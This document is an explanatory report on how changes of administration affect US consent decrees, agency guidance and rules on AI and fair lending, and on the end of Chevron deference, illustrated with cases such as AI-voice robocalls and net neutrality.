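Three weeks before the Townstone ruling, a judge in Tennessee ended a settlement with Trustmark National Bank one day after the government asked. The only reason given in Mays's *Order Terminating Consent Order and Dismissing with Prejudice* (2025) is "For good cause shown." The government had accused Trustmark of redlining, which means avoiding loans in mostly Black or Hispanic neighborhoods. The Justice Department also tried to end several settlements of similar claims against other lenders. The table combines results from Consumer Finance Monitor's *More Early Terminations of Redlining Consent Orders* (2025) and *Court Denies Early Termination of Lakeland Bank Redlining Consent Order* (2026).

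| Company | Request to the court | Did outside groups oppose it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameris Bank | End the decree early | No | Granted, May 2025 |
| Trustmark National Bank | End the decree early | No | Granted, May 2025 |
| Evolve Bank and Trust | End the decree early | No | Granted, May 2025 |
| Patriot Bank | End the decree early | No | Granted, June 2025 |
| Townstone Financial | Vacate the judgment and refund the penalty | Yes | Refused, June 2025 |
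| ESSA Bank & Trust | End the decree early | Yes | Refused, July 2025 |
| Lakeland Bank | End the decree early | Yes | Refused, mid-2026 |

Patriot and Lakeland are the most useful cases to compare. The Justice Department told both courts, in the same words, that the bank had "demonstrated a commitment to remediation" and had substantially complied. Both banks still had money to distribute from their loan subsidy funds for the neighborhoods concerned. Patriot's court accepted the bank's promise to distribute the rest. Lakeland had about $4.2 million of its $12 million fund left, Banking Dive reported, and Judge Claire Cecchi denied the government's request, writing that "a promise to reach substantial compliance in the future is not substantial compliance." She left the government free to ask again.

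ESSA was much closer to finishing. It had spent its whole loan fund and had $173,000 left to spend on advertising and community outreach, according to National Mortgage News' *Judge rejects DOJ's bid to end bank's redlining settlement*. Judge Michael Baylson still held the bank to the remaining three years of its decree. The fair housing groups had argued that a cautious bank would probably stop this work once the decree ended, and ESSA's lawyer admitted he was unsure whether the work would continue.

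Seven cases before seven judges cannot prove that opposition caused the difference in outcomes. The groups may have picked the cases where the most work remained. But a judge needs someone to explain what a company still has to do, and when a motion is unopposed, both parties want the judge to think very little remains.

A judge's involvement does not always protect consumers' money either. The CFPB persuaded a court to reopen its settlement with the Pennsylvania Higher Education Assistance Agency, a student loan servicer, and reduce what borrowers would receive. Two other CFPB court settlements ended early, one with the mortgage lender Trident and one with Affinion, which sold identity theft protection and had paid all its redress before a court released it in February 2026.

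### How much has to change before a decree can?

The Supreme Court set the usual test for modifying a decree in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Boston officials had agreed to build a jail with single cells, then asked to put two people in some of them because the number of inmates had grown. The Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that the proposed revision suits the new situation. A party ordinarily cannot rely on a change it expected when it signed. Presidential elections come every four years, so new leadership alone should not be enough to justify modifying a decree.

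Midpage's *United States v. ESSA Bank & Trust* lists *Rufo* among the key cases cited in Baylson's ruling. Townstone and the CFPB had also invoked *Rufo*'s flexible approach, arguing that the discoveries in the agency's files were a change in circumstances.

An agency can sometimes change the law. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB amended its main fair lending rule to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. CFPB's *Toyota Motor Credit Corporation*, a page on an older Toyota case, describes the amendment. A lender bound by a decree based on disparate impact could now cite it as a significant change in the law. The judge would have to decide how much weight to give a change made by the agency that wanted to end the decree.

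Two later Supreme Court cases concern governments under court orders. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), Texas had promised in a consent decree to improve health services for children on Medicaid, but argued that a federal court could enforce the promise only where the state was also violating federal law. The justices unanimously disagreed, but said courts should return control to state officials once the decree had achieved its aims. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), Arizona officials wanted relief from orders about funding for students learning English. A 5-4 majority told the lower courts to be more flexible and to consider whether the state was now complying with federal law by other means. It warned that long-running orders can bind officials to their predecessors' policies.

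### Should one administration bind the next?

The majority in *Horne* cited Michael McConnell's *Why Hold Elections?* (1987), which makes the democratic objection to consent decrees. An administration normally cannot stop its successor from changing policy. But it can settle a lawsuit by promising to follow a policy it already likes, and have a court enter the promise as a judgment. The next administration then needs a judge's permission to change course, even if voters elected it to do so. Officials may also use a friendly settlement to get something the legislature would have refused.

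The best reply is that settlements like Townstone's mostly bind the company. McConnell was mainly concerned with cases where the government was the defendant and promised to govern in a certain way. After a CFPB or FTC settlement, a new administration can still stop bringing similar cases, rewrite its rules and ask Congress to change the law. It only loses the power to release that one company without a judge's agreement. Congress also chose to require a court's approval when the CFPB settles a lawsuit. Cecchi pointed out that Lakeland had accepted the terms as consistent with its business interests and that, in return, the settlement resolved the claims against it.

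That reply is weaker when a settlement requires something the law does not. Lakeland, for example, had to open two branches in Newark, which no statute requires of banks generally. Courts have long allowed remedies to go further than the law a company allegedly broke, so such terms are not improper, but the later administration has a fairer complaint about them. Its objection would be stronger still against a decree that made an AI developer run pre-release safety tests, since no older federal statute plainly requires them. If the decree settled a deception case, for instance over tests the company advertised but never ran, the testing requirement would at least remedy a recognized violation.

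### A decree that nobody polices

A court can keep a decree in force, but the agency still decides whether to check that the company obeys it. On January 24, 2025, a court entered a settlement that banned Draper & Kramer Mortgage from residential mortgage lending for five years and made it pay a $1.5 million penalty. In May the CFPB wrote to the company that it would stop monitoring the decree and "take no steps to enforce" it. CFPB's *Draper & Kramer Mortgage Corporation* explains that the company had paid the penalty and had stopped making home loans, and that the agency wanted to use its staff on discrimination cases with overt bias and identified victims, and on protecting servicemembers and veterans.

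The CFPB did not need the judge's permission because the decree did not change. It also stopped monitoring compliance with some other orders while leaving their terms alone, according to Cornerstone Research's *Consumer Financial Enforcement After Six Months of the Trump Era CFPB* (2025). The FTC could likewise stop checking, without court approval, whether Rite Aid obeys its ban on facial recognition.

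Outside groups can do little about this. They may persuade a judge to keep a decree, as they did with ESSA and Lakeland, but the Supreme Court said in 1975 that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if it was meant to benefit them. A state that joined the original case is in a better position. Otherwise, compliance depends largely on the company. Provident, the bank that bought Lakeland in 2024, said after losing in court that it would fulfill the original terms.

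A later administration can still enforce a decree that an earlier one neglected. Draper & Kramer's lending ban should run until about January 2030, a year after the next president takes office, so new leaders at the CFPB could start enforcing it again. They could not do the same with the orders against Toyota and Navy Federal, which the agency has already ended.

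## What happens to guidance and rules when leadership changes?

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, three of them about AI, in a single notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency did not ask for comments, and the withdrawals applied the same day. Other agencies dropped AI guidance even less formally, some by deleting web pages. In nearly every case, the statute that the guidance explained is still in force. A legislative rule is harder to undo because an agency must normally propose the change, take comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. So far this has done little to protect AI oversight because agencies have written few AI rules that way.

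### Why an agency can drop guidance in a day

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to seek public comment on legislative rules but exempts interpretations and statements of policy, so agencies can issue guidance quickly. In September 2023, for example, the CFPB (2023) announced in guidance on its website that a lender using AI could not pick its reasons for refusing credit from the checklist on the agency's sample form if none of them was the real reason.

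The exemption also covers withdrawals, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). In 2006 the Labor Department had told employers that mortgage loan officers were generally not entitled to overtime pay. In 2010 it told them the opposite, again without inviting comment. An appeals court held that the department needed notice and comment to reverse a definitive reading of its own regulation. All nine justices disagreed, reasoning that an agency that may issue an interpretation without taking comments may also change or repeal one without them.

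People who have relied on an informal policy have some protection. The Obama administration created DACA by memorandum for immigrants brought to the country as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending the program, partly because officials had not properly considered how much people had come to depend on it. But AI guidance gave companies nothing comparable to the work permits that DACA recipients received.

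When the CFPB withdrew guidance documents, it wrote that parties understand guidance to be "generally non-binding," and that it would give low priority to cases against companies that had departed from the withdrawn documents. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the FTC later justified their own withdrawals in very similar words. The CFPB gave two other reasons. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the cost of compliance, and it had "no pressing need" for interpretations because it was cutting back its enforcement. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final."

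In HUD's *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026), its fair housing office said it was withdrawing every guidance document that failed "one or more" of three criteria: a statute called for the guidance, its interpretation was consistent with the law, and it reduced compliance burdens. Statutes seldom call for guidance, so most documents would fail the first criterion alone. HUD's *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (2025), a memo that took effect "upon receipt," had told the office's staff about the withdrawals in September 2025, more than six months before the public notice.

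Democratic appointees have moved just as fast. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency had rescinded eight policy statements from 2020 by April 1, 2021, ten weeks after President Biden took office. Most had relaxed requirements during the pandemic, but one explained how the CFPB would apply the ban on "abusive" practices. The agency issued a new statement on that subject in 2023 and withdrew it in May 2025.

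Needing a vote can slow an agency down when it wants to change a policy. On January 27, 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took AI guidance off its website, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Its commissioners had never voted on that guidance. They had voted on the EEOC's enforcement plan, which made employers' use of AI a priority, and Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) noted that the plan would stay in effect until a quorum could change it. President Trump had just fired two commissioners, which left the EEOC without a quorum until October 2025. Commissioners had also approved guidance on workplace harassment by a vote, and the need for another vote kept it in place for an extra year. The ABA Journal reported that the commission rescinded it in January 2026 without notice or comment, to the dismay of Charlotte Burrows, one of the fired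 commissioners.

### Which AI guidance has gone?

The table covers the main AI guidance that federal agencies have withdrawn or replaced since January 2025, plus one FTC policy unrelated to AI. The EEOC and the Labor Department removed pages without a formal notice, so their entries are based on Cooley's list. The entry on FTC staff posts comes from Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*.

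| Date | Agency | What it withdrew or replaced | Legal duty that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | EEOC | Documents on AI hiring tools and disability (2022) and on AI hiring tools and other discrimination (2023); a fact sheet on wearable monitors (2024) | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act; the Americans with Disabilities Act |
| By February 2025 | Labor Department | A bulletin on AI and wage, leave and polygraph law; best practices for AI at work (both 2024) | The wage, leave and polygraph statutes |
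| By February 2025 | Labor Department's contractor compliance office | Guidance on AI and equal opportunity for federal contractors (2024) | Title VII; statutes protecting disabled workers and veterans |
| May 12, 2025 | CFPB | Circulars on AI credit denials (2022 and 2023) | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act's duty to give reasons |
| May 12, 2025 | CFPB | A circular on algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion (2024) | The Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules on background reports |
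| August and September 2025 | FTC | Three staff posts, two on harm to consumers and one on open-weights models | Section 5 |
| September 17, 2025 | HUD | Guidance on targeted housing ads (2024) | The Fair Housing Act |
| January 2026 | FDA | Guidance on software that advises clinicians (2022), replaced with a looser version | The 2016 statute on which software is a medical device |
| August 2026 | FTC | Its earlier position that it could bring disparate-impact cases | The ban on intentional discrimination in lending; Section 5 |
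| September 9, 2026 | FTC | A policy statement on health apps (2021), unrelated to AI | A 2009 statute and a 2024 legislative rule |

The credit circulars show that withdrawing guidance can change little in law. Both the statute and a binding regulation still require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The withdrawal did remove the 2022 circular's warning, summarized by the law firm Krieg DeVault, that a model's complexity is no defense. A lender could now try that defense without contradicting current guidance, but it would have to explain to a court how it gave accurate reasons for a decision it did not understand.

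Federal contractors are the exception in the table. Much of their duty to check for discrimination came from President Johnson's 1965 executive order, which Trump revoked on January 21, 2025. The guidance and the main duty it explained disappeared within weeks of each other. Contractors still have to obey Title VII, which does not require the same regular monitoring.

For employers generally, the larger change was in enforcement, because the EEOC, the main federal enforcer, has mostly stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. Few employers set out to make a screening tool discriminate, so a complaint about one is likely to rest on disparate impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC has eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, who help build such cases. In September 2025 the agency also told its field offices to close charges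 that rested only on disparate impact. Title VII expressly provides for these claims, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal it, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* pointed out. Workers can still sue for themselves, as applicants have done over Workday's hiring software.

The FTC went further and disclaimed the power to bring such cases. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that Section 5 contains no ban on discrimination and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. It also argues that businesses can protect themselves from disparate-impact claims only by balancing outcomes by race, which the commission considers unconstitutional. Rohit Chopra had taken the opposite view as a commissioner. He argued that direct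 evidence of racist intent is hard to find, so comparing outcomes is often the only way to uncover hidden discrimination. That argument is particularly strong for algorithms, which may disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

The FTC will still bring cases over intentional discrimination under the credit law. Its new statement is also guidance, which binds neither the public nor the commission, so later commissioners could withdraw it as easily as the current ones withdrew older policies. The same is true of its 2026 statement on state AI laws.

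HUD issued two AI documents in May 2024, one on advertising and one on tenant screening (HUD, 2024), and has withdrawn only the advertising document by name. The tenant-screening document does not appear in the April 2026 notice or among the 13 further withdrawals that Williams (2026) listed in July in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. It may no longer be in effect, however, because HUD told staff in September 2025 to focus on intentional discrimination and rescinded all guidance that conflicted with this, as Beverly and Howard told National Apartment Association members in *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*.

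Companies that followed the old guidance may even need to correct their past conduct. HUD encouraged anyone whose conduct fit the guidance but may have violated the Fair Housing Act to take "immediate actions" to address it. The department would count those actions in their favor, but it did not promise to forgo enforcement, and it reminded them that individuals can sue within two years.

Still, some guidance lasts for decades because nobody in power wants to remove it. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers can show that a hiring test with unequal results is related to the job, were issued in 1978 and have stayed in place through seven changes of party in the White House. The EEOC's 2023 document applied them to algorithms. The EEOC now plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and projected final action for November 2026 and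 an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the plan to the White House for review in October.

### What it takes to change a rule

The FTC's policy on health apps was much better protected against a change in leadership than the AI guidance, because an earlier commission had written it into a regulation. In 2021 the FTC voted 3-2 to declare that a regulation based on a 2009 statute required health and fitness apps to tell users about data breaches. It threatened fines of $43,792 per violation per day. In 2024, after taking public comments, it amended the regulation to cover these apps expressly.

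The commission rescinded the 2021 statement on September 9, 2026, according to ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps*. It called the statement "contentious" and of minimal benefit, and said the later rule had superseded it. The vote was unanimous, since all the commissioners were now Republicans. But CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed apps were still covered. To exempt them, the FTC would have to amend the regulation again.

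Repealing a rule would mean publishing a proposal, giving the public time to respond, answering the significant comments and explaining the final decision. Courts can then review the explanation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Officials had concluded that carmakers would install automatic belts that people could easily detach, which would save few lives. But the officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule as it would justify making one.

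*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made the test easier to meet. The Federal Communications Commission had begun treating isolated swear words on television as indecent, after years of tolerating them. The Court held 5-4 that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. An agency must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. New leaders can therefore change a rule because they weigh the costs and benefits differently, as long as they justify the change.

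Rules take longer to undo than guidance, but agencies can still change them repeatedly. HUD could drop its advertising guidance with a memo, but in 2026 it had to publish a proposal to remove its disparate-impact regulations. HUD (2026) counted three final rules on that subject since 2013, so the procedure has not kept its policy stable. The EEOC's AI guidance disappeared in the administration's first week, while the CFPB's amendment on disparate impact in lending took until April 2026 and the Department of Health and Human Services spent most of 2025 preparing a proposal to drop its disclosure requirements for AI in medical records software.

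In April 2025, Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful and to skip notice and comment where they could. He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act's "good cause" exception, which usually covers emergencies and cases where taking comments would serve no purpose. An agency that uses the exception to avoid an argument about policy takes a considerable risk in court.

Congress can remove recent rules faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets it cancel a rule by a joint resolution that needs only a simple majority in each house and cannot be filibustered in the Senate. The deadline is roughly 60 days in session after Congress receives the rule. If the session ends before then, the next one gets a new period, so in early 2025 Congress could cancel rules from as far back as about August 2024. The president must sign the resolution or Congress must override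 a veto, which is why these resolutions mostly succeed just after the White House changes party. They will be of little use to the Democratic majorities arriving in January 2027, since Trump can veto any resolution against his own agencies' rules.

A cancellation under the act is also harder to reverse than an ordinary repeal, because the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The act can apply to guidance as well. In 2018 Congress cancelled a 2013 CFPB bulletin on discrimination in car loans, although the CFPB's list records the bulletin as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The AI circulars on the same list would be easier to restore. The agency withdrew them itself, so a future director could reissue them word for word.

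### Chips, cars and medical software

Three binding measures on AI have also fared very differently since January 2025. The most ambitious was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department published five days before Biden left office. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, exempted close allies from many of the limits, and controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime.

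A binding rule could disappear that quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department make and change export controls without notice and comment, and largely exempts them from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Biden's officials had used the same flexibility to issue the rule in their last week. The act remains in force, so a later administration could impose similar limits just as fast.

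The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration kept its crash-reporting order for automated vehicles but loosened it. Since 2021, the agency has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order relies on a statutory power to demand safety information, so the agency did not have to write a legislative rule. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the requirement, which Tesla disliked. Instead, the agency announced changes in April 2025 that took effect in June. Companies got five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer had to report some less serious ones involving driver assistance. Dropping the order would have been about as easy procedurally as amending it. A likely reason the agency kept it is that regulators use the reports to find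 defects and would have had to investigate with less information.

The FDA has changed its policy on medical software within limits set by statute. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly and treated software that gives one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

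This loosening affects AI tools that doctors use, and a later FDA could reverse it without asking Congress. But neither version changed the four conditions. Software that analyzes medical images, for example, still falls outside the exemption, so developers of AI for reading scans know they need authorization whichever party runs the agency. Developers of tools that recommend a treatment have less certainty.

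### Does slow procedure make rules last?

In *Sticky Regulations* (2018), law professor Aaron Nielson defended slow rulemaking, which lawyers usually treat as a defect and call ossification. An agency often needs companies to spend money now on the expectation that a rule will still apply years later. Companies know that the agency's current leaders cannot promise that their successors will keep the rule. But if repeal is slow and uncertain, companies have more reason to believe the rule will last, and so to invest in complying. An agency can therefore choose the slow procedure when it wants to commit to a policy and use guidance when it wants flexibility.

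Nielson's argument favors a rule over guidance when AI oversight depends on companies building something expensive, such as a testing laboratory or a system for tracking dangerous incidents. A company has less reason to build one because of a guidance document that may be gone after the next election. But slow procedure delays making a rule as much as repealing it, and the next Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to overturn a rule finished late in a president's term. The argument also concerns a rule's legal force, not its enforcement. Even a rule that is hard to repeal gives companies much less reason to invest if the agency stops enforcing it.

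The first Trump administration's record in court is the best evidence that procedure can stop a hurried reversal. Agencies normally win about 69% of challenges to their actions, an average across eleven studies in Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*. The administration's final win rate was roughly 22%, according to a running count by New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. Davis Noll (2021) analyzed the administration's success rate in *Tired of Winning*, which accompanied that count.

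The count includes, as losses, cases in which an agency withdrew its policy after someone sued. That is sensible for measuring whether a policy survived, but it makes the figure lower than a count of court rulings alone would be, and comparison with the 69% baseline less exact. The figure also depends on which lawsuits are included, which is why Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* described the administration's exact environmental record as a "moving target". The institute was not a neutral observer either. Davis Noll and Pries disclosed that it had filed briefs in several cases challenging the administration's policies.

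None of this is likely to explain away so large a gap. Hostility from Democratic appointees doesn't explain it either, since the administration won only 36% of challenges before Republican-appointed judges, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges*, while four earlier presidents won 68% to 84% before judges appointed by their own party. The administration also did badly on every type of legal question, with win rates published by Bloomberg Law ranging from 24% in disputes about notice and comment to 30% in disputes about whether a statute allowed the action.

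The 22% win rate covers only changes that were challenged in court, so it does not mean that 78% of all the administration's changes failed. In a later study covering several presidents, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) found that most major rules are never challenged, and opponents presumably challenge the weakest ones. An agency that loses can also try again with better reasons, a tactic that Davis Noll and Pries called "regulatory whack-a-mole." Procedural requirements are therefore better at delaying the repeal of a rule than at preventing it.

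Comparable figures for the second term are harder to find. Stern, writing for the Association of American Universities, cited a Law360 review of more than 400 cases against the administration. The administration had won 83 and lost 150 by January 12, 2026, a success rate of just over 35%. But the review covers challenges to many kinds of federal policy, including research funding, so it cannot show whether agencies have become better at repealing rules. It is even less relevant to AI guidance, because *Perez* removes the notice-and-comment argument that opponents often use against hasty repeals.

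### What companies did next

Companies received plenty of advice about the missing guidance, but there is very little evidence of what they did. The day after the EEOC took down its AI pages, Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that experts saw no reason for employers to change their plans. Cooley told clients to keep their AI compliance programs, train their staff and maintain human oversight, because federal discrimination law still applied and states were adding requirements. The National Law Review also stressed that removing guidance does not repeal a law, and found that the EEOC's AI page had become a set of broken links and a YouTube video.

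Law firms earn money from compliance work, so their advice is weak evidence that clients followed it. The landlords' association offers stronger evidence because it had wanted less federal oversight. It had lobbied HUD to withdraw some of the old guidance and called the changes "promising developments," but it still reminded members that private lawsuits and state and local enforcement were unaffected. Companies that face those risks have good reason to keep testing their software. Companies in states with little enforcement have less reason to do so, especially if their applicants never learn that an algorithm rejected them.

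Credit would be a good area in which to study whether withdrawing guidance changes behavior. Lenders still have to send refusal letters, so researchers could compare the reasons given before and after the circulars were withdrawn in May 2025. If lenders that use AI began giving vaguer or less accurate reasons, the circulars had been affecting their behavior even though the law stayed the same.

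## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

Until June 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if it reversed the previous administration's reading. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and their answer usually stands until Congress amends the law or a higher court disagrees. Most federal AI oversight applies old statutes to a new technology, so it depends heavily on how courts read them. The change restrains both agencies that want to regulate AI and agencies that want to stop, but only when they rely on a new reading of a statute. An agency can still drop a case or delete its guidance without a new reading.

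### How Chevron worked

Chevron deference began with a deregulatory policy. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld this reading in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), using a two-step test that Chief Justice John Roberts later described in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

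At step one, a judge used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to see whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the agency had to follow Congress. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept, at step two, any "permissible" reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the law differently. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave several examples of questions that statutes leave open. One is whether a chain of amino acids needs a specific sequence to count as a "protein," a type of product the FDA regulates.

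*Brand X* (2005) made agency readings even easier to change. The Supreme Court held that an agency could adopt its own reading of a statute after a court had chosen another one, unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. The Court had said in *Chevron* that an agency could change its reading and still receive deference. Together, these rules meant that an agency could lawfully give the same words a new meaning after each election.

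The Supreme Court had last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts still relied on the doctrine in 2024. Justice Kagan cited a count of more than 18,000 federal decisions that mentioned the case.

### What replaced it

In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. On June 28, 2024, six justices sided with them and overruled *Chevron*. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law." He reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it, and that judges must find that meaning and reject any agency reading that differs from it.

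Judges may still consider an agency's interpretation of a law, and under *Skidmore* (1944) they give it more weight if it is thorough, consistent and based on expertise. Roberts added that an interpretation is especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept it since. Interpretations about AI can seldom meet that test, because Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, long before the agencies now applying them had to consider machine learning.

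The justices mainly disagreed about whether an unclear statute has a correct meaning. Kagan thought Congress often leaves a real choice open, and she wanted experts who answer to an elected president to make that choice rather than judges, who do not. She expected courts to dominate questions including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Roberts thought the law already contained an answer, even if it was hard to find. He also complained that *Chevron* left people who had to plan around agency decisions "in an eternal fog of uncertainty."

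Agencies kept a good deal of power. The table lists what *Loper Bright* did not change, with an example from AI oversight where there is one.

| What survives | How courts treat it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express delegation: Congress lets an agency define a term, or uses a flexible word such as "reasonable" | They set the outer limits and respect the agency's choice within them | The power to exempt some robocalls from the consent requirement |
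| Fact-finding | They defer if the evidence supports the finding | Whether a new AI medical device is substantially equivalent to an older one |
| Policy choices within clear authority | They check that the agency explained itself and considered the important issues | Which automated-vehicle crashes companies must report |
| Enforcement discretion | They seldom review a decision not to bring a case | The EEOC's closure of charges that rest only on disparate impact |
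| Earlier precedents | They keep past rulings that upheld specific agency actions | Few, because most of these rulings have nothing to do with AI |

Express delegation is the most valuable of these powers for anyone drafting an AI law, but it has limits. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld the Labor Department's power to set a minimum salary for exempting white-collar workers from overtime pay, because Congress had told the department to define and delimit the exemption. Two months later, a Texas judge struck down the department's latest increase in that minimum. He found that the increase gave salary so much weight that it displaced the test Congress had written, which is based on the work people do.

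### The robocall law and AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans many calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. Congress defined neither term. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the ban covers AI-generated voices.

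The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) argues briefly that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. The commissioners added that the law has no exception for technology said to be as good as a live agent. Twenty-six state attorneys general had asked for this reading, and nobody who commented opposed it.

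Suppose a telemarketer used an AI voice without consent, and a customer sued. Under *Chevron*, the judge would first have asked whether Congress had settled the matter in 1991. If the judge thought "artificial" might mean only the robotic speech of that era, the statute was ambiguous, and the judge would have deferred to the FCC's plainly reasonable reading that the word covers AI voices. The customer would have won on this point. But a later FCC could have announced that an AI agent holding a live conversation was not "artificial". Courts might have found that reading reasonable and deferred to it too, and customers would have lost much of their protection without any change to the statute.

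The Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute, gives companies 60 days to challenge many FCC orders in a federal appeals court. Some courts concluded that once the deadline had passed, trial judges had to follow the order even if they thought it was wrong, so a judge in those courts would not have considered whether to defer under *Chevron*.

The Supreme Court rejected that conclusion in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a case about junk faxes. McLaughlin had sued the healthcare company McKesson on behalf of many recipients, some of whom received their faxes through online services. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that an online service is not a "telephone facsimile machine." The trial judge treated this ruling as binding and broke up the class action, which left McLaughlin with $6,000 in damages for 12 faxes. The Supreme Court held 6-3 that trial judges in such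 cases must interpret the statute themselves, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. The decision helped the plaintiffs because the FCC had narrowed the law, but defendants can also use it to challenge an FCC ruling that broadened the law.

A telemarketer can therefore argue that the FCC's ruling on AI voices was wrong, even if it never challenged the ruling before. It would probably lose, because "artificial" naturally describes a computer-generated voice and the FCC could point to a 2023 appeals court opinion that described the term in much the same way. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025), a blog post for companies that make such calls, also warned them that they still need consent.

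The outcome is probably the same with or without Chevron deference, but it now lasts longer. If the FCC reversed its ruling, customers could still sue and ask a judge to apply the wording of the 1991 act. The act sets minimum damages of $500 per violation, so a campaign of a million unlawful calls could cost $500 million. To prevent such suits, the FCC would have to use its express power to exempt certain calls, and Congress limited that power.

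More ambitious rules are less secure. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (September 2024) proposes a rule requiring callers to disclose that a call is AI-generated. The act's ban on artificial voices without consent does not obviously include a duty to disclose them, so the FCC would have to find a clear basis for that duty elsewhere in the act.

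Judges who interpret a statute independently of the agency can disagree with one another. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that text messages are "calls" under the plain words of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), without relying on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that texts are not "telephone calls" under a separate part of the act that lets people sue over violations of the do-not-call rules. Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* warns that courts may now decide such questions one by one until the appeals courts agree. A company that uses AI to write marketing texts can no longer count on one FCC ruling to settle its duties nationwide.

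### How a court ended the fight over net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow websites for their own commercial or other reasons. The legal fight was over how to classify broadband, because the Communications Act lets the FCC regulate a "telecommunications service" heavily, like telephone service, but not an "information service."

The FCC treated internet access as an information service under Presidents Clinton and Bush. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court upheld that classification for cable internet service because the statute was ambiguous and the FCC's reading was reasonable. The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, under Obama, and reversed itself in 2018, under Trump. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld both decisions under *Chevron*. In 2024, under Biden, the FCC restored the 2015 classification.

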